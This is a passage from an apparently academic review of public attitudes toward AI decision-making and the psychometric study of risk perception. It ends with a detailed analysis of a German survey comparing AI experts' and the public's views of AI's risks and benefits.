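Jungherr and colleagues also tested three explanations of why some people support military AI more than others. The most successful was that people judge military AI as they judge AI in general. Respondents who thought AI beneficial were considerably more supportive across the six uses. The second was that support depends on people's views of military force, and hawkish respondents were more supportive. The third was that some people object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less likely to support fully autonomous lethal force, but the objection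 did little to predict support for military AI in general.

Contrary to their prediction, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their own country can't do without. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested. But the finding shows that people can think a technology is risky and still accept its use, so a government that read high perceived risk as opposition would have misjudged these respondents.

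Support also varied with people's trust in particular countries, which has nothing to do with how well an AI system works. People in Europe who distrusted Russia were more supportive, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States.

### Doctors, judges and managers in 20 countries

Most people will encounter an AI doctor or manager before an autonomous weapon. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Respondents feared AI judges the most in nearly every country, and AI journalists the least.

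Dong, Conway and colleagues attribute these fears to people's sense that AI falls short of the human traits a job requires. Participants said how much each occupation required traits such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could have them. The larger the shortfall, the more a person tended to fear AI in that job. People in different countries disagree about what makes a good doctor, for example, and about whether a machine could have those qualities. The researchers used both differences to predict how fears would vary from country to country, and the data supported their predictions.

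Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. India's high ranking is surprising because Dreksler and colleagues found that Indians are often more positive about AI than Americans or Britons, but people can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still not want it to hear their court cases.

People can fear AI in an occupation without refusing to let it make decisions, though, and an occupation's name doesn't specify how much authority the AI would have. "Judge" covers both traffic fines and murder trials, which may partly explain why AI judges look so much worse here than AI mediation did in the German rent dispute.

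### Do people object to the error or to the machine?

People seem to object to AI decisions partly for reasons other than expected mistakes, so proof of better performance may often fail to win them over. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants preferred people to machines for morally weighty choices in medicine, law, war and driving. The preference remained even when the machine's decision turned out well.

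Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making decisions because they don't think a machine has a complete mind. Participants who saw machines as less able to think and feel were more averse to their decisions. On this view, a parole board should at least be able to understand what prison is like, and a good record of predicting reoffending doesn't make up for lacking that ability.

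They then tried three ways of making machines more acceptable: limiting them to advice, making them seem more able to feel, and making them seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove. People accept advice from machines more easily, which fits the wider research. Biały and colleagues found that people tend to be more supportive of AI where it adds to what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement.

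The participants in 2018 had never used a chatbot that could discuss their problems with them. People who now do so every day may see more of a mind in the machine, which could have weakened the aversion. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral judgements written by people with others written by OpenAI's GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. So the aversion can't be due only to a dislike of machines' moral reasoning. But these participants were rating short written answers that had no consequences for anyone.

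The military survey supports part of Bigman and Gray's account. People in all nine countries were least willing to accept a machine that kills on its own, and killing is among the weightiest moral decisions. Yet the principled objection hardly affected their views of most other military uses. Jungherr and colleagues also cite Horowitz and Maxey (2026), who found two kinds of opponents of lethal autonomy. Some hold a moral conviction that a human must make such decisions. Better performance would persuade only the others, whose views depend on how effective the weapon is and what it leads to.

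### When people prefer the machine

In several studies, people favoured AI over a human. For *In AI we trust?* (2020), Araujo, Helberger and colleagues gave 958 adults in the Netherlands scenarios in which either an AI or a human expert had made a decision. The participants were worried about automated decisions in general, but they often rated a specific decision by an AI as highly as one by an expert, or higher.

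Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people making estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts who made forecasts for a living, though not experts in AI, relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. These findings concern advice, however, and a forecaster who takes an algorithm's advice still makes the final forecast.

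Some people say they would let an AI system do more than advise. *European Tech Insights 2021*, from IE University in Spain, reports a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans were in favour. About two-thirds of people in Spain supported the idea, while a similar share in Britain opposed it. The question combined two proposals, and the first, having fewer politicians, is popular on its own. Nobody was about to carry out the second, so people could also support it as a way to complain without having to live with the result.

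The German study of legal AI found no support for a version of one natural explanation for such answers, that people turn to machines when they distrust the humans in charge. People who thought Germany's courts were unfair were no keener on AI mediation than people who thought them fair. The average rating of the courts' fairness was only 3.2 out of 5, so there were enough doubters for a strong effect to have shown up. Pew's finding that 60 per cent of Americans want AI to play no role in governing the country doesn't rule out the explanation, because people can distrust both politicians and AI.

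## How do psychologists measure what makes a risk frightening?

Long before AI agents were a concern, people rejected some technologies that specialists considered safe and accepted others that killed thousands every year. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr looked for a rule behind these choices that would help governments decide how safe is "safe enough". He assumed that trial and error had already led society to an acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of driving, flying and using electricity, and that he could work out this balance from accident records and economic figures. This method, called revealed preferences, infers what people want from what they have done.

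Starr's best-known estimate was that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give skiing as an example of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an involuntary one. If the estimate held for AI, someone who chooses to let an agent book her holiday would tolerate far more risk than a claimant whose benefit office uses an agent without giving her a choice.

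The figure of 1,000 is uncertain, though. Starr thought that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit for both kinds of activity, so the ratio between the two curves would stay constant. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to his data and found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. With those powers, each doubling of the benefit would shrink the ratio nearly twentyfold, and it would reach one where the curves cross.

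Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves much either. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points, and he had placed one of them (natural hazards) arbitrarily because it had no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger affected what people would accept, but they doubted that anyone could measure this effect from accident statistics.

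"Voluntary" may not be the right word for what Starr had noticed. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) compares sailing your own boat with travelling on a car ferry. Both trips are voluntary, so some other quality must separate them. One possibility is control, since the sailor steers.

### From ratings to factors

A group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, decided to ask people directly. Their first study appeared in 1978 and began what researchers call the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on set scales and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings. The method has five steps:

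1. The researchers choose the hazards. The 1978 list had 30, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power.
2. Participants rate how risky each hazard is. They think about the risk of dying, put the hazards in order, give the least risky one a 10 and score the others in proportion, so that a 20 means twice as risky.
3. Participants rate the qualities of each hazard on nine seven-point scales. These cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the exposed people understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent death, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much gut-level dread it causes, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
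4. The researchers average the answers for each hazard, which leaves it with one risk score and nine quality scores.
5. The researchers reduce the nine qualities to a smaller number of factors.

The last step is possible because the qualities overlap. Hazards that people call voluntary also tend to be ones that they call controllable and well known, so the three scales partly measure the same thing. Factor analysis combines overlapping scales into a single score:

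F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Here z₁ is a hazard's score on the first scale, converted to a common unit, and w₁ is the weight that scale receives. A computer picks the weights so that the first factor captures as much of the variation among hazards on all nine scales as possible. The second factor captures as much as possible of what remains, without being correlated with the first. Researchers then check how closely each scale is tied to each factor (its "loading") and choose a name for the factor that, in their judgment, fits the scales most closely tied to it.

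Two factors can summarise the nine scales very well and still predict perceived risk badly. The researchers must therefore test how well the factors predict the risk scores from the second step.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

The Oregon psychologists asked four groups to judge how risky the 30 hazards were: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and their spouses, college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional group), and a small group of risk-assessment experts. The table shows how some of the hazards ranked in each group, with 1 as the riskiest.

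| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

Every group ranked motor vehicles, handguns and smoking near the top. The experts differed most from the others on nuclear power, which they thought was less risky than swimming. But the lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club ranked nuclear power much lower than the other two lay groups did, and its members worried much less about pesticides than the students did.

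Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared the risk ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they had found for 25 of the hazards. *Rating the Risks* (1979) reports a correlation of 0.92 for the experts, so high that they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. For the lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62.

Ignorance of the death rates doesn't fully explain the weaker match. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but their risk ratings differ from their own estimates, so something besides annual deaths must affect the ratings. Across the 30 hazards, lay risk ratings rose with ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Those two ratings, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings of the League members and students almost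 perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, although Sjöberg objects that these experts were general risk assessors with no special knowledge of most of the hazards.

People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but people considered them more familiar, less dreadful and much less risky.

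Part of the disagreement over nuclear power was about facts. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The study's death toll leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the numbers aren't quite comparable, but many respondents were still picturing a far bigger disaster than the official analysts were. So a high rating for catastrophic potential reflects a belief about what could happen, which may be right or wrong, as well as any emotional reaction.

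### Dread risk and unknown risk

Later studies, which covered more hazards and 18 qualities instead of nine, produced the two factors that researchers now treat as standard, usually citing Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). The first, dread risk, is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood.

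Nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both factors. Nerve gas and coal mining scored high on dread but seemed well understood, while microwave ovens and water chlorination seemed poorly understood but caused little dread. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both. Dread predicted laypeople's views better than the other factor did. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

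Unknown risk matters more when people judge what an accident means for the future. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 university students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and to rate how much it would warn society of similar or worse accidents to come. The ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the hazards' scores on dread, 0.71 with their scores on unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice in a fatal accident, but a small accident in a technology that nobody seems to understand can make them think the whole technology is more dangerous than they had supposed.

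The psychologists had the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in mind. It caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. A government that considered only the number of victims would have expected almost no reaction.

### One feeling behind two judgements

According to the affect heuristic, people often judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their overall feeling about it. If they like it, it seems useful and safe. A person who rates nuclear power as risky may therefore never have considered its risks separately from everything else about it.

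Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested this in two ways. They first put people under time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feeling. This strengthened the tendency to rate things high in benefit as low in risk. In a second study, they gave people information meant to make a technology more or less attractive, which changed judgements of both risk and benefit. People who read that a technology was very useful, for example, also came to think it safer, even though they had read nothing about its safety.

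Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across three technologies. They did not replicate one part of the pattern, since reading that a technology had few benefits did not lead people to think it riskier.

In the 30-hazard studies, by contrast, average ratings of risk and benefit were almost unrelated. This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, because one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no one's liking for motorcycles could influence both ratings. People may also differ in how they think. Slovic and colleagues cite an analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted participants into types. Some saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous, as the affect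 heuristic predicts. Others saw a trade-off, with some activities both risky and highly beneficial.

### The same hazards in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study as closely as they could. In August 2013 they recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed answers from 75 of them. The 30 hazards came out in nearly the same order as before, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Participants judged handguns, nuclear power and smoking to be among the riskiest, and food colouring, home appliances and vaccinations among the least risky.

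Two factors again accounted for most of the variation among hazards on the nine scales (84 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in 1978). Fox-Glassman and Weber found that these factors explained 60 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk.

Several details had changed, including which factor control belonged to. In 1978, the control scale loaded mainly on the unknown factor (−0.83, against −0.24 on dread). In 2013, it loaded mainly on dread (−0.88, against −0.34 on the unknown factor). The signs are negative because a high score means that people can control the risk. Voluntariness had also moved towards dread. Both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison, so the shift may not be real. But the usual definition of dread risk, which lists lack of control first, describes the later studies better than the first one.

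In 2013, hazards with high scores on the unknown factor received lower risk ratings, since the dangers of handguns and cigarettes are well known. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) likewise concludes from several decades of work that novelty has little effect on risk perception. This is compatible with the students' answers about accidents, because people can think an unfamiliar technology is fairly safe and still change their minds quickly after the first bad accident.

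Americans in 2013 also seemed more content with the risks around them. They judged the present level of risk acceptable in 66 per cent of cases and too high in 26 per cent, compared with 40 and 50 per cent in 1978. Many of the hazards have become safer since then, though the League members of 1978 may have had stricter standards.

The hazards rated riskiest were no longer the ones that people most wanted to make safer. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet on average people considered their level of risk about right. This fits the distinction between perceived risk and acceptability, but the figures are odd. The participants who had rated risks also wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer, and it is hard to believe that Americans worry that much about skiing but so little about guns. Someone should repeat this part of the study before anyone relies on it.

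### Epidemics, vaccines and a thousand other risks

The 30 hazards came from the 1970s, so it is worth checking whether the two factors appear with other hazards. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, the scales for catastrophe, dread and fatality formed one factor, and the scales for what the public and scientists don't know formed another. The scales for lack of control and involuntary exposure were less consistent, forming a third factor in two of the four cases.

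Control was grouped with the unknown qualities in 1978, with dread in 2013, and sometimes by itself in the recent health surveys. These surveys looked at one disease or vaccine at a time, whereas the older studies compared many hazards, so some of the difference may come from the method. Even so, a researcher who asks only about dread can't assume the answers will also cover people's feelings about control.

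Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence. One factor, much like dread, dominated and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The evidence for a separate unknown factor was weaker. The second factor explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and whether a risk was new or poorly known was related to the first factor at least as strongly as to the second. With this many risks, the division into dread and unknown may be too simple.

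Researchers may also find only the qualities they ask about. Hussain and colleagues explained 82 per cent of the variation in average risk ratings with the nine scales alone, and 91 per cent after adding data on free association, in which people say what words a term brings to mind. People's associations evidently contain something relevant to risk that the nine scales miss.

Conversely, a scale can draw out a concern that people wouldn't have raised themselves. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey by Earle and Lindell that asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites. Respondents never mentioned future generations, although people in the rating studies appear to care about them when a scale includes them.

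Researchers also have to decide whose risk they are asking about. Sjöberg finds that people usually rate a risk as larger for others than for themselves, and that the difference is larger when they think they have more control, as with smoking, and small for nuclear power. If the question doesn't specify whose risk is meant, people seem to rate the risk to others. In a Swedish survey in 1999, the difference was unexpectedly large for information technology. Sjöberg concluded that people thought they could protect themselves from its dangers, whether or not they could.

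### Does averaging make the model look better than it is?

Sjöberg's main objection is to the fourth step of the method, where researchers average everyone's answers. The model explains 60 per cent or more of the variation in perceived risk when researchers use averages, but he says it explains only about 20 per cent when they use individual answers. Averaging removes real disagreements as well as careless answers, so the averages look much tidier than anyone's actual opinions.

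The numbers below are made up to show the effect. Four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk.

| Person (constructed data) | Bicycles: dread, risk | X-rays: dread, risk | Nuclear power: dread, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Ben | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Carla | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Dev | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 6 |
| **Average** | **3, 3** | **4, 4** | **5, 5** |

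In the bottom row, average dread and average risk match exactly, so dread explains 100 per cent of the variation in average risk. Among the 12 individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.4, so dread explains just 16 per cent of the variation (the square of the correlation). Relying on the averages alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how well dread predicts an individual's risk ratings. Dev, for example, dreads X-rays more than nuclear power but thinks nuclear power is twice as risky.

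The relationship between dread and perceived risk disappears when we look at one hazard at a time. Ann and Carla dread nuclear power equally, but Carla rates it riskier. Ben and Dev also dread it equally, but Dev rates it riskier. For each of the three hazards, knowing how much a person dreads it doesn't help predict that person's risk rating.

The real data show the same thing in a milder form. When Slovic and colleagues went back to the answers of their 95 lay participants, they found a correlation of 0.68 between dread and perceived risk across the averages for the 30 hazards. When they compared people's answers about a single hazard, the correlation averaged 0.19, and was 0.24 for nuclear power and 0.07 for bicycles. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 46 per cent for 0.68 and less than 4 per cent for 0.19.

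The psychologists who built the model replied that they had designed it to explain why people treat some hazards differently from others, and they thought a more stable picture of the hazards was worth losing information about individuals. They also gave two reasons to expect low correlations within a single hazard even if the theory is true. Some people use extreme numbers freely, while others avoid them. And if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some people think it riskier than others do.

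A study by Gardner and colleagues supports this last point. They deliberately recruited 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including members of an environmental group, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships familiar from the averages also appeared in this group.

Sjöberg and his opponents were partly arguing about two different changes. Most researchers who stopped averaging also stopped comparing hazards and began comparing people, so either change could have weakened the results. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), a study in Santiago, Chile, separated the two changes and found that each reduced the explained variation by a similar amount. Averages do exaggerate the model's power, as Sjöberg says, but part of the drop he points to comes from comparing people instead of hazards. *Participant-focused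 analysis* (2008) suggests that the classic model may also account for differences among people once researchers include social and demographic circumstances.

Which of the two kinds of analysis a government should use depends on what it needs to know. Averages can help it predict which of several technologies will alarm the public most, but they are a poor guide to why people disagree about a particular technology. They are therefore a poor guide to why experts and the public disagree about AI, since both groups are judging the same thing.

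Sjöberg also thinks the original model left out an important quality, which he calls "unnatural risk" or "tampering with nature". People may object to a technology because it interferes with something they think humans should leave alone, however many deaths they expect it to cause. Adding this factor improves the model's predictions considerably. In some of his data, it also accounts for much of what dread had seemed to explain, which suggests some of what researchers recorded as fear was closer to moral disapproval.

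Sjöberg also doubts that dread causes people to see a hazard as risky. They may dread it because they already believe it is dangerous, and the correlation would look the same either way. The affect experiments provide better evidence about cause, because the researchers changed what people read about a technology and then measured the effect. But the researchers manipulated how favourably people viewed the technology, which is a broader feeling than dread, so the experiments don't settle whether dread itself makes a hazard seem risky.

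## Do dread and unfamiliarity explain the gap over AI?

An AI agent with authority would probably score high on both dread and unknown risk. It is new, few people understand how it works, and a claimant whose benefit office uses one did not choose it and cannot control it. If the public feels these qualities more strongly than experts do, dread and unfamiliarity could account for much of the disagreement. To find out, researchers would have to measure dread and unfamiliarity in both groups. The closest study compared the two groups in detail but measured neither.

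### The Aachen survey

In *Charting the AI perception gap* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. They used answers from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, gives the ratings in full.

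A survey company recruited the public sample to match the German population in age, gender, social status and region. For the expert sample, Brauner and colleagues approached about 450 people through their own contacts and published email addresses, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and the others claimed to be well informed or to have basic knowledge. The typical expert was about 15 years younger than the typical member of the public, and nearly four in five experts were men. The researchers did not adjust for either difference, so some of the gap may be due to age or gender rather than expertise.

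Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be like in ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity". They said how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted the answers from six-point scales to a scale from −100 to 100, so one step on the original scale is worth 40 points.

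| Average over all 71 statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit, as in Pew's American comparison. All four differences are larger than chance would be likely to produce, but none is much more than half a step on the original scale. The researchers' test statistics imply that expert status accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's average risk ratings and 3 per cent of the variation in their average benefit ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, roughly three in ten members of the public saw less risk than the average expert.

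Participants also rated the risk to society, but Brauner and colleagues left those answers out of their analysis because they closely matched the answers on personal risk. The study's risk figures therefore all measure personal risk, which people may judge by their own circumstances. An academic who builds AI has less reason than most to fear for her career, and the experts gave a low risk rating to the statement that AI "threatens my professional future" (−13, against 15 for the public).

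### Where the groups disagree

The experts and the public differed most on how likely AI is to be humorous (62 points), destroy humanity (56), favour certain groups of people (54) and improve our health (50). The public thought the destruction of humanity more likely than the experts did, though still unlikely. The experts thought the other three more likely than the public did, so they expected more of one well-known harm, biased AI, as well as more benefits.

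These are the ratings for some of the statements closest to autonomous authority, with two about catastrophe for comparison.

| In ten years, AI … (experts / public) | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 |
| flies aeroplanes autonomously | 45 / 25 | −13 / 37 | 49 / 14 |
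| drives cars independently | 60 / 69 | −11 / 36 | 55 / 22 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 |
| administers justice | −6 / −29 | 40 / 65 | 22 / −26 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | 55 / 25 | 56 / 58 | −2 / −30 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 57 / 34 | 50 / 53 | 19 / −10 |
| makes political decisions | 4 / −17 | 55 / 63 | −5 / −31 |
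| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | 1 / −23 |

The groups' views on loss of human control differed mainly in how likely they thought it was. The public thought it would probably happen, and the experts thought it probably wouldn't. Both considered it risky, and the experts rated its overall value slightly lower than the public did (−51 against −46), so an expert who seems relaxed about losing control of AI may just not expect it to happen.

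The small differences in this table mean little. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. Individual ratings varied so much that the average of 25 ratings has a margin of error of roughly 20 to 25 points either way. The 42-point gap over the likelihood of losing control is well outside that margin, but the 13-point gap over its risk is within it.

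A pattern across several statements is more trustworthy. The experts saw far less risk than the public in AI that flies aeroplanes, drives cars or chooses medical treatments. The two groups gave similar risk ratings to AI with power over people's jobs, politics or wars, but not to AI with power over justice. If dread of powerful machines were the main cause of the disagreement, the gaps in perceived risk should be widest over political decisions and warfare, but they are narrow there. Where the risk ratings are similar, the groups disagree about benefit. On hiring, for example, they saw almost the same risk, but the public thought AI would be useless and the experts were neutral about its usefulness.

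*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers also found two main clusters among the 71 statements. One contained supportive systems, such as health monitors, which both groups generally approved of. The other contained autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Both groups recognised the second cluster, but the public was quicker to treat everything in it as a severe threat. This difference fits the dread explanation better than the individual ratings do, though the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the experts' own ratings for warfare and hiring were not reassuring.

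Some of the public's risk ratings are hard to explain by dread of any kind. The gaps in perceived risk were among the widest for AI that "explains its decisions" (62 points), "helps us to have better relationships" (64) and "creates many jobs" (50). The public rated all three as somewhat risky, though each describes a benefit. It rated only three of the 71 statements as less risky than the midpoint of the scale: AI that is humorous, makes valuable art or keeps elderly people company. The experts rated 18 below the midpoint. Many members of the public may have been rating their feeling about AI in general, whatever the statement said. Others may have doubted the promised benefits and pictured, for example, the jobs that AI would destroy.

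Brauner and colleagues suggest that the experts' more varied ratings reflect a more nuanced view. That is probably part of the explanation, but each statement was rated by 25 experts and about 230 members of the public, and averages from smaller groups vary more by chance.

### How much does risk count against benefit?

Two people can agree on how risky and how useful AI is, yet disagree about whether it is a good thing, because one of them gives risk more weight. Brauner and colleagues tested for this with a regression, a method that finds the weights that best predict one rating from others. They averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements and predicted that person's overall value from risk and benefit. On the scale from −100 to 100, the results are:

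Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

If a member of the public rates AI's risk 10 points higher than her neighbour does, the equation predicts that she will value AI 3.6 points less. Her benefit rating would have to be about 5.1 points higher to offset this (0.361 / 0.703 = 0.51). For an expert, 3.1 points more benefit would offset the same 10 points of risk (0.195 / 0.623 = 0.31). Risk therefore counts about half as much as benefit for the public and about a third as much for the experts.

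Researchers often prefer standardised weights, which are measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) instead of points, because they make it easier to compare scales on which answers are spread differently. The preprint labels its weights β, which often means that they are standardised, but both of its equations include a constant, which an equation with standardised ratings does not have. Calculating standardised weights from the study's correlations gives −0.33 for risk and 0.66 for benefit among the public, and −0.23 and 0.64 among the experts. With these weights, an increase of one standard deviation in risk is offset by an increase in benefit of 0.50 standard deviations for the public and 0.35 for the experts. The difference between the groups remains but is smaller. A drawback of standardised weights is that they depend on how much each group's members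 differ from one another, so the same change in standard deviations may be a different number of points for experts and for the public.

The estimate of the experts' weight on risk is also imprecise. It could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.09 and −0.30, and the public's between −0.33 and −0.40. These ranges don't overlap, so the groups probably differ, but the "third" for experts could easily be a fifth or nearly a half. Brauner and colleagues ran a combined regression to confirm the difference, but it can't test whether risk counts more for one group than for the other, because its single term for being an expert only moves the whole equation up or down.

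The result also depends on whether the researchers compare people or statements. When they averaged the ratings of each statement and compared the 71 statements, the public and the experts gave risk almost the same weight (−0.504 and −0.483). The experts gave more weight to benefit, at 0.795 against 0.710. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the public sample, reports that risk and benefit explain 96 per cent of the differences in value between statements and 82 per cent of those between people. The public therefore gives risk more weight than the experts do when the analysis compares which people like AI, but this difference almost disappears when it compares which uses of AI they like.

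The gap in overall value comes from the two groups' different ratings of risk and benefit, and almost none of it comes from the different weights they give those ratings. If the public kept its own ratings but combined them with the experts' equation, its average value would stay at about −20, because the experts' lower constant cancels out their lighter weight on risk. If the public kept its own equation but used the experts' average ratings, its value would rise to about zero, slightly higher than the experts' own. About 14 points of that rise come from the higher benefit rating and 6 from the lower risk rating.

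On these figures, the public is less favourable mostly because it expects less good from AI, and only secondarily because it sees more danger. This counts against an explanation based on dread but doesn't rule it out, because under the affect heuristic a person who fears AI will also rate it as less useful. Members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and the link was weaker among experts (−0.30), so the public may rely more on a single overall feeling. But the correlation would look the same if people who had found AI useless disliked it for that reason and then rated it as riskier.

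### One question about risk cannot measure dread

The Aachen study can't show that dread causes the gap, because it didn't measure dread. It asked one question about personal risk, with answers from "low-risk" to "high-risk". Someone might answer "high-risk" because they find the prospect terrifying or because they expect frequent small errors. The study also didn't ask whether people thought AI was new, catastrophic, involuntary or poorly understood.

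Single questions let the researchers cover 71 statements in about ten minutes. Random misunderstandings tend to cancel out over many answers, but not if everybody misreads the question in a similar way. The public rated the personal risk of AI that destroys humanity at 42, the same as AI that decides who gets an important loan. Hardly anyone can believe that these would be equally bad. People probably lowered the first rating because they didn't expect it to happen, so the answers mix likelihood with severity. If the experts mixed them differently, the two groups were answering slightly different questions. The groups also took the survey in different languages, the experts in English and the public in German.

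### Where does AI fall on the two dimensions?

The Basel Risk Norms, Hussain and colleagues' ratings of 1,004 risks, include AI and cover the nine classic qualities, such as dread, novelty and control. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky things were, and another 2,360 rated the qualities. The ratings could in principle show exactly where AI falls between, say, vaccination and nuclear energy. But Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. Anyone rating AI then was probably thinking of films, phones or self-driving cars.

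Participants also saw only a word or two for each risk, so their ratings of "artificial intelligence" can't distinguish a system that advises a benefits officer from one that stops the payment itself. Some of the scales suit AI badly. On one, participants rated whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed, which hardly applies to a wrongly refused benefit. Hussain and colleagues analysed ratings averaged across all participants, so their results can't show whether experts would rate AI differently.

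Dread and unfamiliarity did not separate cleanly in the Basel ratings, so they are hard to treat as two separate explanations. A person's unease about a system she doesn't understand may already be part of her dread of it.

Psychologists in Italy asked 300 workers, some in IT and some in other sectors, to rate seven digital threats for dread and for how unknown they seemed, and sorted the workers into four profiles. This design is close to one that could test whether dread and unfamiliarity explain the gap over AI. But IT workers are not necessarily AI experts, and threats such as malware and phishing come from criminals. People may judge an AI system quite differently when their own government has put it in charge of their benefits.

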